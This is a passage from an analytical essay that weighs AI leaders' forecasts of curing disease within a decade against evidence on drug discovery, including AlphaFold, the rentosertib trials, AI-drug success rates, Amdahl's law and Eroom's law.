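Amodei's second piece of evidence is that people could have made many discoveries sooner. He says that biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The delay was partly due to missing data. In 1987 Japanese researchers had found only some strange repeated DNA, and nobody knew what it did. In 2005 other researchers noticed that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, using genome databases that did not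 exist in the 1980s. Experiments in 2007 then showed that the system protects bacteria. A brilliant AI in 1990 might have guessed some of this, but it could not have found the matches without those databases.

His other example is the mRNA vaccine, whose co-inventor Katalin Karikó got little support for many years. She already had the idea but lacked money and allies, so being more intelligent might have helped her very little. AI could help people like her if it judged neglected proposals better than grant committees do. A 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues suggests that such neglect is common. After 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, papers in their fields by people who had never worked with them rose by about 8 per cent, and the additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

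Amodei observes that successful projects are often "scrappy" rather than lavishly funded, and concludes that ingenuity matters more than resources. To support this, he would also need to count the projects that failed. If 1,000 small projects produce five breakthroughs and ten large ones produce one, most breakthroughs come from small projects, but a large project is 20 times as likely to produce one.

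### From discovery to treatment

With ten times as many discoveries from AI, medicine would speed up tenfold only if they became treatments at the usual rate or better, and that rate has varied a lot. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up 101 basic-research papers from 1979 to 1983 whose authors had clearly promised a medical use. By 2002, 27 of the ideas had reached a published randomised trial and five had a licence, but doctors used only one of them widely. In 2008 the same group looked at 32 treatments that had succeeded according to highly cited studies. The median time from the first description of the discovery to the first such study was 24 years.

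CRISPR led to an approved treatment faster, but it still took 11 years, which is longer than the whole period in Amodei's forecast. In 2012 researchers showed that they could direct it to cut DNA at a chosen place, and in 2023 British regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders.

Better tools have not reliably brought more drugs. McCarty notes that the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Cheaper sequencing did not make drug development cheap, though the number of drugs per dollar might have fallen even faster without the new tools.

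Amodei would answer that people did all this work, and that AI would speed up the later stages too. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, but that was 15 years after Karikó and Drew Weissman published the discovery that made them practical.

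The forecast depends heavily on how long discoveries take to reach patients. Suppose AI makes ten major discoveries a year for ten years, and every one leads to a treatment. If each takes a year to reach patients, about 90 do so within the decade. If each takes five years, about 50 do, and if each takes 11 years, as CRISPR did, none do.

### What Hassabis and Amodei have promised

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar forecast in a *60 Minutes* interview, which AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future* dates to 20 April 2025. CBS News reports that he thinks the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could "maybe reduce that down from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". He was more cautious two days later, when he wrote in a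 post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* that AI could help to "perhaps one day even solve all disease".

The ten years that Hassabis mentioned is usually how long a drug's entire development takes, including trials in people, so faster design would save only part of that time. His company, Isomorphic Labs, uses AI to design drugs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he believed drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient". Isomorphic's cancer drugs had not yet reached clinical trials at the time.

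Amodei went further in a November 2026 video for prospective Anthropic investors. *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his forecast that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The letter to investors from Anthropic's founders more cautiously describes AI as "potentially curing" such diseases. Doctors and drug company executives quoted by NDTV reject the timetable.

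The date is close to the one in his essay, which imagined such results seven to 12 years later, between 2031 and 2036. But the essay had more conditions, and its five to ten years start only when powerful AI exists. If that happened in 2028, they would end between 2033 and 2038, so the new deadline would leave little time for setbacks. The essay also suggested that cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95 per cent while some rare cancers persisted, and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He warned that his predictions would almost certainly be wrong in the details.

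Hassabis's remark about weeks refers to designing drugs. Eradicating a disease also requires trials, factories, money and patients who agree to treatment. Amodei, too, distinguishes between developing a cure and eradicating the disease. He is more confident that AI can invent treatments than that it can overcome poverty and corruption, though he points out that people generally do use new medicines once they exist.

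Hepatitis C shows that a disease can remain common years after a cure is found. Since about 2014, doctors have had pills that cure more than 90 per cent of patients in a few months. The World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had the infection in 2022, many of them without knowing it.

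## What has AI contributed to medicine so far?

AI has given biologists good predictions of protein structures and helped drug companies find promising molecules sooner. It has also helped radiologists find more breast cancers. By late November 2026, no drug whose target and molecule both came from AI had reached the market, though China had approved a drug that AI helped to select. Nearly all of these results came from narrow systems. The best-known results from general models are ideas that worked when tested on cells in a dish.

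### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often within minutes. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If the amino acid at position 20 usually differs between these proteins whenever the one at position 85 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein. Many such clues rule out most possible shapes. AlphaFold then gives a position for each atom and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of the chain.

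John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's typical error in predicting the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method in the same contest had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as biologists had found by experiment.

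NDTV calls AlphaFold a genuine achievement but not proof that AI can cure complex diseases within a decade. A drug company can't tell from a protein's predicted structure whether that protein is the right one to block, whether blocking it would help a patient, or whether the drug would damage the liver. Many proteins also change shape as they work, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how a protein fits together with DNA or with a small molecule such as a drug, but it doesn't resolve the questions about choosing a target, helping patients, and avoiding harm.

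Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in 2023. Even the predictions with the highest confidence scores had errors about twice as large as those in experimental structures, and about a tenth of these predictions were badly wrong. The team recommended treating predictions as hypotheses.

Two studies of drug discovery reached different results. In 2022 Felix Wong and colleagues used predicted structures of 296 *E. coli* proteins to predict which ones 218 antibacterial compounds would bind. When they checked 12 proteins in the laboratory, the predictions were on average no better than chance. Experimental structures gave similarly poor results, so the errors came mainly from the software that fits molecules to proteins. In 2024 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched huge libraries of molecules for ones that would bind two human receptors. About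 half of the molecules they tested bound the first receptor and about a quarter bound the second, whether they used AlphaFold's structure or an experimental one. In some projects, a good predicted structure can therefore be used when no experimental one exists, which saves time at the start.

DeepMind also cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may adopt new tools early, which could explain some of that difference. None of these studies measured an effect on the number of new medicines.

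### Rentosertib, from target to patients

The most complete test of AI in drug design is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs and eventually kills. Existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, the company that developed rentosertib, used AI for two separate jobs:

1. **Choosing the target.** A program called PandaOmics searched data on genes and proteins, scientific papers and grant applications for proteins that might drive the disease. It ranked a protein called TNIK first.
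2. **Designing the molecule.** A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design. One part of the molecule had to form a hydrogen bond with a particular spot on the protein, and a water-repelling part had to fill a deep pocket nearby.

People then made the molecule and tested it in cells, in animals and in 78 healthy volunteers. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate drug. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years, so AI may have saved about two years.

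Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. That may be true of the disease itself, but *AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico's researchers, mentions that TNIK affects TGF-β, a signal that biologists have long known to cause scarring. A specialist could therefore have had reasons to look at TNIK, but there were also reasons to look at many other proteins. The AI's contribution was to pick TNIK out from thousands of them.

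Insilico tested the drug in 71 patients at hospitals in China. This was a phase 2a trial, an early test of safety with a first look at whether the drug works. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and about half of the patients also took one of the standard drugs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the side effects for each group:

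| Group | Patients | Had at least one adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The researchers measured lung function as forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group that took 60 mg once a day (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). People with the disease typically lose around 200 ml a year without treatment, so a real gain of this size would matter a great deal.

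With so few patients, however, the gain may not be real. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to about 245 ml. The trial mainly measured safety, but it was too small to settle that either. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had a serious adverse event, compared with three of 17 on placebo, and the difference could be due to chance or to real harm from the drug. Quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive.

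One patient may have noticeably changed the result. When Insilico announced the trial's results in November 2024, it reported a fall of 62.3 ml for the placebo group, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The published figure was 20.3 ml. *AI Meets IPF* includes an alternative analysis without one placebo patient, whose two lung tests before treatment differed by more than 600 ml. If that patient's capacity rose by about 650 ml during the trial, leaving the patient out would explain the whole difference between the two figures. Insilico's researchers want larger and longer trials.

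The first patient in the phase 3 trial took the drug in September 2026. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the trial aims to enrol 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will run at 47 centres in China and compare how fast lung capacity declines over a year. In Insilico Medicine (2026), Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030.

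Another drug, REC-994, shows why the longer trial is necessary. Recursion, a drug company unrelated to Recursive Superintelligence, found it by using AI to analyse images of cells and identify drugs that made diseased cells look healthy. The company tested REC-994 in 62 people with a disease of the blood vessels in the brain. After a year, scans suggested that the higher dose was shrinking the damaged areas. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

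### Do drugs found with AI succeed more often?

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic count of how many AI-discovered drugs had passed each phase of trials. It covered drugs from companies that had used AI from the start.

| Phase | Drugs that finished it | Drugs that passed | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
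|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safety) | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| 2 (first signs of effect) | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The usual success rate in phase 1 is between 40 and 65 per cent, so the bottom of the first interval is slightly above the usual range. AI seems to help chemists choose molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates. The phase 2 result is close to the usual rate, but it comes from only ten drugs, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Jayatunga and colleagues calculated that if both rates held and phase 3 went as usual, between 9 and 18 per cent of the drugs that enter trials would eventually succeed, instead of 5 to 10 per cent.

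Doubling the success rate would be a big improvement, but the comparison may overstate AI's contribution. The study included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and researchers often already know that people tolerate such drugs. Some companies may also have chosen well-understood targets. And a harmless drug can pass phase 1 and still fail later because it doesn't work.

PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer, more favourable figure: 45 per cent of drugs from AI-based companies advance from phase 2, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. It warns that the data are limited. Reliably testing a difference that large would require nearly 70 drugs that had finished phase 2, seven times as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had.

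Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also reports better results in phase 1 and doubts that the advantage will last. One of her examples is a Verge Genomics drug that did not get past an early trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed in phase 2 in 2023. It was safe but worked no better than a placebo, which fits the pattern in Jayatunga's table. Chemists can predict fairly well how a molecule will behave in the body, but predicting whether changing one protein will cure a disease is much harder.

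### Has anyone approved a drug designed with AI?

The answer depends on what counts as a contribution from AI. *谁将摘得“首款上市AI药物”桂冠？* (杜, 2026), an article from China's pharmaceutical trade paper, describes definitions that range from the broadest, which counts any use of AI, even if a company only used it to search the literature, to the strictest, which requires AI itself to have made the key discovery by proposing a new target or molecule.

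| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | Narrowed over 100 candidates to nine and helped to refine the final molecule | Conditional approval in China |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | Under review in the United States |
| MDR-001 | Obesity | Generated molecules and predicted their effects | Phase 3 |
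| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Found the target and generated the molecule | Phase 3 |

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug that AI discovered or designed.

China approved mprosevir in September. According to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, the scientists began with a library of 49 billion compounds, each tagged with a piece of DNA that identifies it. Laboratory screening using the tags left just over 100 candidates. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active. The model saved the team from testing over 90 molecules, but the laboratory screening had already eliminated almost all the compounds. Global Times also says that AI played a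 key role in the next two years of work, but doesn't describe that role. The scientists took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing the trials, which is fast. Mprosevir is an AI drug under the broad definition, but probably not under the strict one.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, could be next. Takeda, which bought the drug from the biotech company Nimbus, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. In two large trials, about 70 per cent of patients on the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that over 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, more than two and a half times the share on the existing drug. These results are strong evidence for the pill but weaker evidence for AI,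 because Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and aimed at a protein that other companies were already targeting. According to AIAIAI.FYI, even Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the first approved AI drug.

MDR-001 and GB-0895 also act on the same targets as existing medicines. MDR-001 is a pill that imitates the hormone GLP-1, as injected weight-loss drugs do. 杜 reports that in a 24-week trial with 317 people, those on the highest dose lost 10.3 per cent of their weight. The company took four and a half years to reach phase 3, compared with the usual seven to nine. Choosing a proven target removes much of the risk that a drug will fail because its makers misunderstood the disease, but it also means that these drugs don't show whether AI can supply that understanding. Only rentosertib tests this, and its phase 3 results aren't due until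 2029.

On the broad definition, patients have benefited from AI since 2020. That February, researchers at BenevolentAI searched for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, using software that links facts from the medical literature. The software led them to baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. In a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12 per cent of those who got baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not. The FDA fully approved this use in 2022. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so they might have tried baricitinib anyway, but probably later.

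There is also good evidence that AI helps with diagnosis. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those who worked without it. The radiologists using AI also had 44 per cent fewer scans to read, because the AI selected which ones needed a second opinion. This result is larger and clearer than any for an AI-designed drug, and the program that produced it only reads breast scans.

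### What Vertex found

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed a technology executive's claim that AI would cure 90 per cent of human disease in seven years as "complete BS," according to Mint. NDTV reports that Vertex had tested roughly 50 AI companies on a search through 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own.

Vertex develops drugs and would profit from a tool that worked, so this deserves some weight. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing when Vertex ran the tests, how long the companies had, or what counted as a working drug. Most drug projects fail, whoever runs them. If each company had a 2 per cent chance of producing a successful drug, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that all 50 would fail. Producing a drug "on its own" is also a high standard, which Insilico's software did not meet with rentosertib,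 since people made and tested the molecule. Leiden's account is good evidence against the idea that a company can buy an AI system and get a medicine out of it, but much weaker evidence on whether AI makes a team of chemists faster.

Drug companies' contracts suggest similar caution. Singh notes that several partnerships announced in 2025 at over $5 billion each included upfront payments of only 2 per cent, or $100 million on a $5 billion deal. The rest depends on whether the drugs succeed. The terms show that buyers won't yet pay in advance for a higher success rate, but not that they think AI is useless. Drug companies often structure deals this way because most candidates fail.

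### What general models have done

AlphaFold and Chemistry42 can't read a paper on liver disease and suggest an experiment. A general language model can. Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in 2025, is a set of agents that all run on the company's Gemini model. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and the system works through several steps:

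1. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. Another checks them for errors and for novelty.
3. The hypotheses compete in pairs. Agents debate which of the two is better, and each hypothesis gets a rating like a chess player's.
4. Another agent combines and improves the best ones, which then compete again.

Gary Peltz, a doctor and researcher at Stanford, used the system to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. He asked how changes in the way cells switch genes on and off might cause the scarring, and which drugs might reverse it. The system suggested three groups of proteins that control this switching. Peltz's team grew tiny pieces of human liver tissue from stem cells, added a substance that causes scarring, and treated the tissue with drugs against each group. Drugs against two of the three groups reduced the scarring,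 including vorinostat, which doctors already use against a type of cancer. Peltz had also picked two targets himself, and the drugs for those did not help.

Two successes out of three is a good score, although five targets are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. The suggestions were also not entirely original, since other researchers had already reported that blocking either of the two successful groups reduced liver scarring in animals. The system found promising ideas in a very large literature and gave them to someone who could test them, which is useful because many good ideas sit unused in old papers.

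Novelty was also in doubt in the system's most famous success. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matters for antibiotic resistance, but had not published their answer. When they put the question to the co-scientist, its top hypothesis after two days matched their answer. *New Scientist* later pointed out that a 2023 paper by the team, which the system could read, contained an important part of the answer. The system still had to connect that part with the question, which other scientists who read the paper had apparently not done.

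Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, did more of the research process. FutureHouse's leader is Sam Rodriques, the biologist with the story about the rubber gasket, and in 2025 his team asked Robin to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. It suggested drugs to test, and people did the laboratory work. Robin then analysed the data, identified one drug that had worked, and proposed an experiment to find out why. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, an eye drop that Japanese doctors use for glaucoma, which worked better than the first drug.

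The project took about two and a half months. Robin comes closer than the co-scientist to Amodei's "virtual biologist" because it used the result of one experiment to choose the next. But the experiments used a single type of cell in a dish, and other scientists had already linked the protein that ripasudil blocks to macular degeneration. A drug that helps these cells clear waste may not help a patient's sight, so the result is a reason to run a trial, as Peltz's result in liver tissue was.

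Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much credit Claude deserves. The group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, the *New York Times* reported. If that is right, the researchers had given Claude part of the answer. Claude may still have saved them work by connecting their findings with other research, but that takes much less ability than discovering the enzymes without those findings. The full record of what the group told Claude, and when, would show who contributed what.

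Penadés's case raises the same difficulty. To show that a model made a discovery, a tester has to know what information it had already been trained on or given. This is easier to establish in Peltz's liver study, because his team ran the experiments after the system made its suggestions.

### Did any of this come from self-improvement?

None of these results came from a system that had improved itself recursively. People designed PandaOmics, Chemistry42, Robin and the co-scientist, and decided when to change them. The co-scientist's hypotheses get better during a session, but Gemini's weights and the agents' instructions stay the same, so the next session starts with the same system.

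Of the narrow systems, AlphaFold 2 comes closest to self-improvement. Jumper and colleagues first trained a version on known protein structures and used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins. They then trained a new version on the known structures and the most confident predictions, and it was more accurate. This is a modest form of self-improvement, much like AlphaZero's training on its own games. But people planned the procedure, and predicting structures more accurately doesn't make AlphaFold any better at designing its successor.

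Claude is a less clear case, because earlier versions wrote much of the code that Anthropic uses to build new ones. If Claude did contribute to the enzyme discovery, then AI has already helped to build a model that contributed to biology. That fits the looser meaning of self-improvement, in which people still run the research. But nobody has shown that AI's help made the model better at biology.

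The record is also weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico chose rentosertib as its candidate in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The drugs now in large trials therefore show what AI could do five or six years ago. Rentosertib will have taken about ten years from the search for a target to its phase 3 results. If a drug that GPT-6 Astra helped design in 2026 took as long, nobody would know until about 2036 whether it worked.

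## What would still slow medicine down if AI made discovery fast?

Trials in people would still take years, and most drugs that entered them would still fail. Drug companies already spend longer testing a drug in people than finding it, so an AI that only sped up discovery would shorten the process by about a third at most. It could help far more if it also predicted which drugs work in patients, because failed drugs use up most of the money and volunteers.

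### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how many drugs get through it. The estimates draw on trial contracts, regulators' records and published success rates. The table applies the paper's averages to 1,000 drugs that begin tests in cells and animals.

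| Stage | Purpose | Time until the next stage | Drugs that start it | Cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and animals | Check that the drug is safe enough to give to people | 2.6 years | 1,000 | $12 million |
| Phase 1 | Test safety in about 50 people per trial | 1.4 years | 680 | $7 million |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs of an effect in about 235 people per trial | 2.3 years | 409 | $21 million |
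| Phase 3 | Prove the effect in about 630 people per trial | 2.2 years | 147 | $89 million |
| Review | Let the FDA check the evidence | 1.4 years | 96 | $3 million |

About 85 of the 1,000 drugs reach the market, nearly ten years after animal tests begin. That time excludes the earlier search for a target and a molecule. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a longer time for the human stage, 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval. It probably counts each phase in full, whereas Sertkaya and colleagues allow for companies that start one phase before finishing the previous one.

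A successful drug costs about $173 million to develop, or $516 million including failures, so two thirds of the money is spent on drugs that never reach patients. Adding the returns investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime brings the total to $879 million. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* cites a well-known older estimate of $2.56 billion. The estimates may differ partly because most earlier studies relied on drug companies' self-reported figures.

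The diseases that Amodei told investors would soon disappear are some of the hardest to treat. Of the 13 areas of medicine that Sertkaya and colleagues compare, drugs succeed least often in cancer (4.1 per cent), the brain and nervous system (6.7 per cent) and the heart and circulation (7.1 per cent), compared with 15.5 per cent for infections.

### The limit that the slowest stage sets

Suppose a drug spends four years in discovery and animal tests and eight years in trials and review. The 12-year total matches the average that Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, gives in Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic*. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 8.4, so development is only 1.4 times as fast.

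Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about processors in 1967. If a share s of the work goes k times as fast and the rest does not change, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

| Change | Time for one drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery ten times as fast | 8.4 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant discovery | 8 years | 1.5 times |
| Trials and review twice as fast | 8 years | 1.5 times |
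| Discovery ten times as fast, trials and review twice as fast | 4.4 years | 2.7 times |

A new drug takes an average of 12 years to develop, four of them before human trials, so halving the time spent on trials and review would save as much time as making discovery instant. Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average to eight years within a decade. Novartis has found that AI can save up to two of the four years before human trials, so unless he expects AI to eliminate that stage entirely, he must also expect savings in later stages.

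The number of drugs that reach patients each year doesn't depend only on how long each one takes, because companies can test many at once. Narasimhan says that 8 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials succeed. At that rate, if companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, they eventually get eight new drugs a year. With 1,000 equally good candidates a year, they would get 80. If AI raised the success rate to 12 per cent, as Narasimhan hopes, they would get 12 from the original 100. In either case, the extra drugs would arrive only after eight years of trials and review, too late for most of Amodei's decade.

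Testing ten times as many candidates would also take ten times as many volunteers. The figures from Sertkaya and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many people take part for each approved drug. It divides the number of volunteers in each phase by the chance that a drug in that phase reaches the market:

102/0.125 + 470/0.208 + 1,890/0.578 ≈ 6,300 people.

The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year. Approving ten times as many would require about three million trial volunteers a year, assuming that failed drugs go through as many trials per phase as successful ones. A higher success rate would avoid much of this need, because fewer people would take part in trials of drugs that fail.

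### Eroom's law

Drug companies have tried to make discovery faster before. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of compounds one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that testing a library of compounds against a protein costs a tenth of what it did in the mid-1990s.

The number of new drugs per dollar kept halving. By 2010, an approved drug cost nearly 100 times as much to develop as in 1950, after inflation. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, puts the fall in drugs per dollar at about 80-fold. In 2012, Scannell and his co-workers named this trend Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because drug research had become steadily less efficient while computer chips improved under Moore's law.

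The trend has several possible causes. Regulators have raised their standards, and a new ulcer drug has to compete with old ones that work well and cost very little. But in 2020, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the decline had stopped around 2010, partly because companies had better information about which drugs to pursue. Still, the record is a strong reason to doubt that faster discovery alone will bring many more medicines, because earlier gains in speed, much larger than any AI has yet delivered, did not do so.

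### Better tests or more compounds?

Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies were testing more compounds with worse tests. They judge a test by its predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking of drugs matches the ranking that a later, more reliable test would give, with results in patients as the final standard. They express it as a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect guide and 0 for a useless one.

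A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose the compounds' test scores and their true value in patients both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. A compound that scores y standard deviations above average on the test will then be, on average, ρ × y standard deviations above average in patients. As a company tests more compounds, its top score rises, but slowly.

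| Compounds tested | Expected top score | True value of the winner if ρ = 0.5 | True value of the winner if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the winning compound as much as testing ten times as many compounds. In Scannell and Bosley's full model of the search for very rare successes, a rise of 0.1 can offset a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, difference in the number of tests.

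Poor tests do even more damage in a series. After each round of testing, the ratio of good drugs to bad ones is

new ratio = old ratio × (share of good drugs that pass) / (share of bad drugs that pass).

Suppose there is one good drug for every 1,000 bad ones, and each of three rounds of testing passes 80 per cent of the good drugs and 8 per cent of the bad. Each round improves the ratio of good drugs to bad tenfold, so half of the drugs that pass all three are good. But if one of the rounds is animal testing, and it passes 80 per cent of the bad drugs as well, that round doesn't improve the ratio, and only one in 11 of the drugs that pass all three is good.

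Scannell and Bosley think that good tests tend to fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. An antibiotic that kills bacteria in mice often kills them in people too, so researchers found many antibiotics and then had less reason to look for more. That leaves diseases such as Alzheimer's, where drugs that worked in mice have repeatedly failed in people. This hypothesis would explain how results could get worse even as the science improved.

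*Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75 to 90 per cent of preclinical results from leading journals. An AI that learned biology from those journals would learn many false results.

AI will help less if it mainly supplies more molecules. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) describes a Novartis project on Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, in which AI designed 15 million compounds and chemists made about 60 of them. The extra designs help only if the program is good at choosing which 60 to make. A program can also become excellent at predicting laboratory results without getting better at predicting what happens in patients. Companies may not notice for years, because they usually judge each test by how well it predicts the result of the next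 one.

AI could instead improve the tests, and some evidence suggests that better tests are possible. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. In 2022, researchers at Emulate, a company that grows human liver cells on small chips, reported that the chips detected 87 per cent of the drugs that had harmed patients' livers after passing animal tests. But they tested only 27 drugs, and Emulate sells the chips. The 2026 review covers efforts to combine such chips with computer models of organs and patients.

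### How much biology does anyone understand?

Narasimhan's main objection to Amodei is that people understand only about 5 per cent of what happens in the human body. He argues that an AI can learn and predict much better in computer code because people understand far more of it. BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma* reports that he joined Anthropic's board in April 2026. He thinks the truth probably lies between the AI companies' forecasts and the drug industry's scepticism.

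Nobody can measure such a percentage, and doctors do not always need to understand a drug to use it. They prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. But they knew it worked from its effects on people who had taken it. The less an AI understands about the body, the more it has to rely on trials, so Narasimhan's objection is a reason to expect that trials will keep medicine slow.

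*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the body may be much harder for AI to model than language. Language models learned from billions of examples of writing, and people could judge their answers in seconds. No medical dataset describes the body in comparable detail, and privacy laws would make one hard to assemble. A treatment's side effects may also take years or decades to appear. The essay's author guesses that researchers have perhaps 0.01 per cent of the data an AI would need to cure ageing.

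One commenter replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tiny pieces of tissue, or test treatments on short-lived animals. Genetically altered zebrafish, for example, can develop cancer within two to four weeks. The author answered that the data for trillions of experiments do not exist, but the experiments would produce those data. A better answer, suggested by Scannell and Bosley's model, is that these experiments would help only to the extent that the tissue and animals resemble patients.

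Cancer researchers still need living animals with tumours to see how several organs affect each other, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Martin Borch Jensen, who founded Gordian Biotechnology, told the publication that AI will get stuck on questions that need data "that we can't scale".

The reader on the forum also suggested simulating the body atom by atom. Such simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at a time. The human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so simulating one person for one year would take about 2 × 10⁵⁰ atom updates. A computer that made 10³⁰ updates a second, far more than any existing machine can, would need about seven trillion years.

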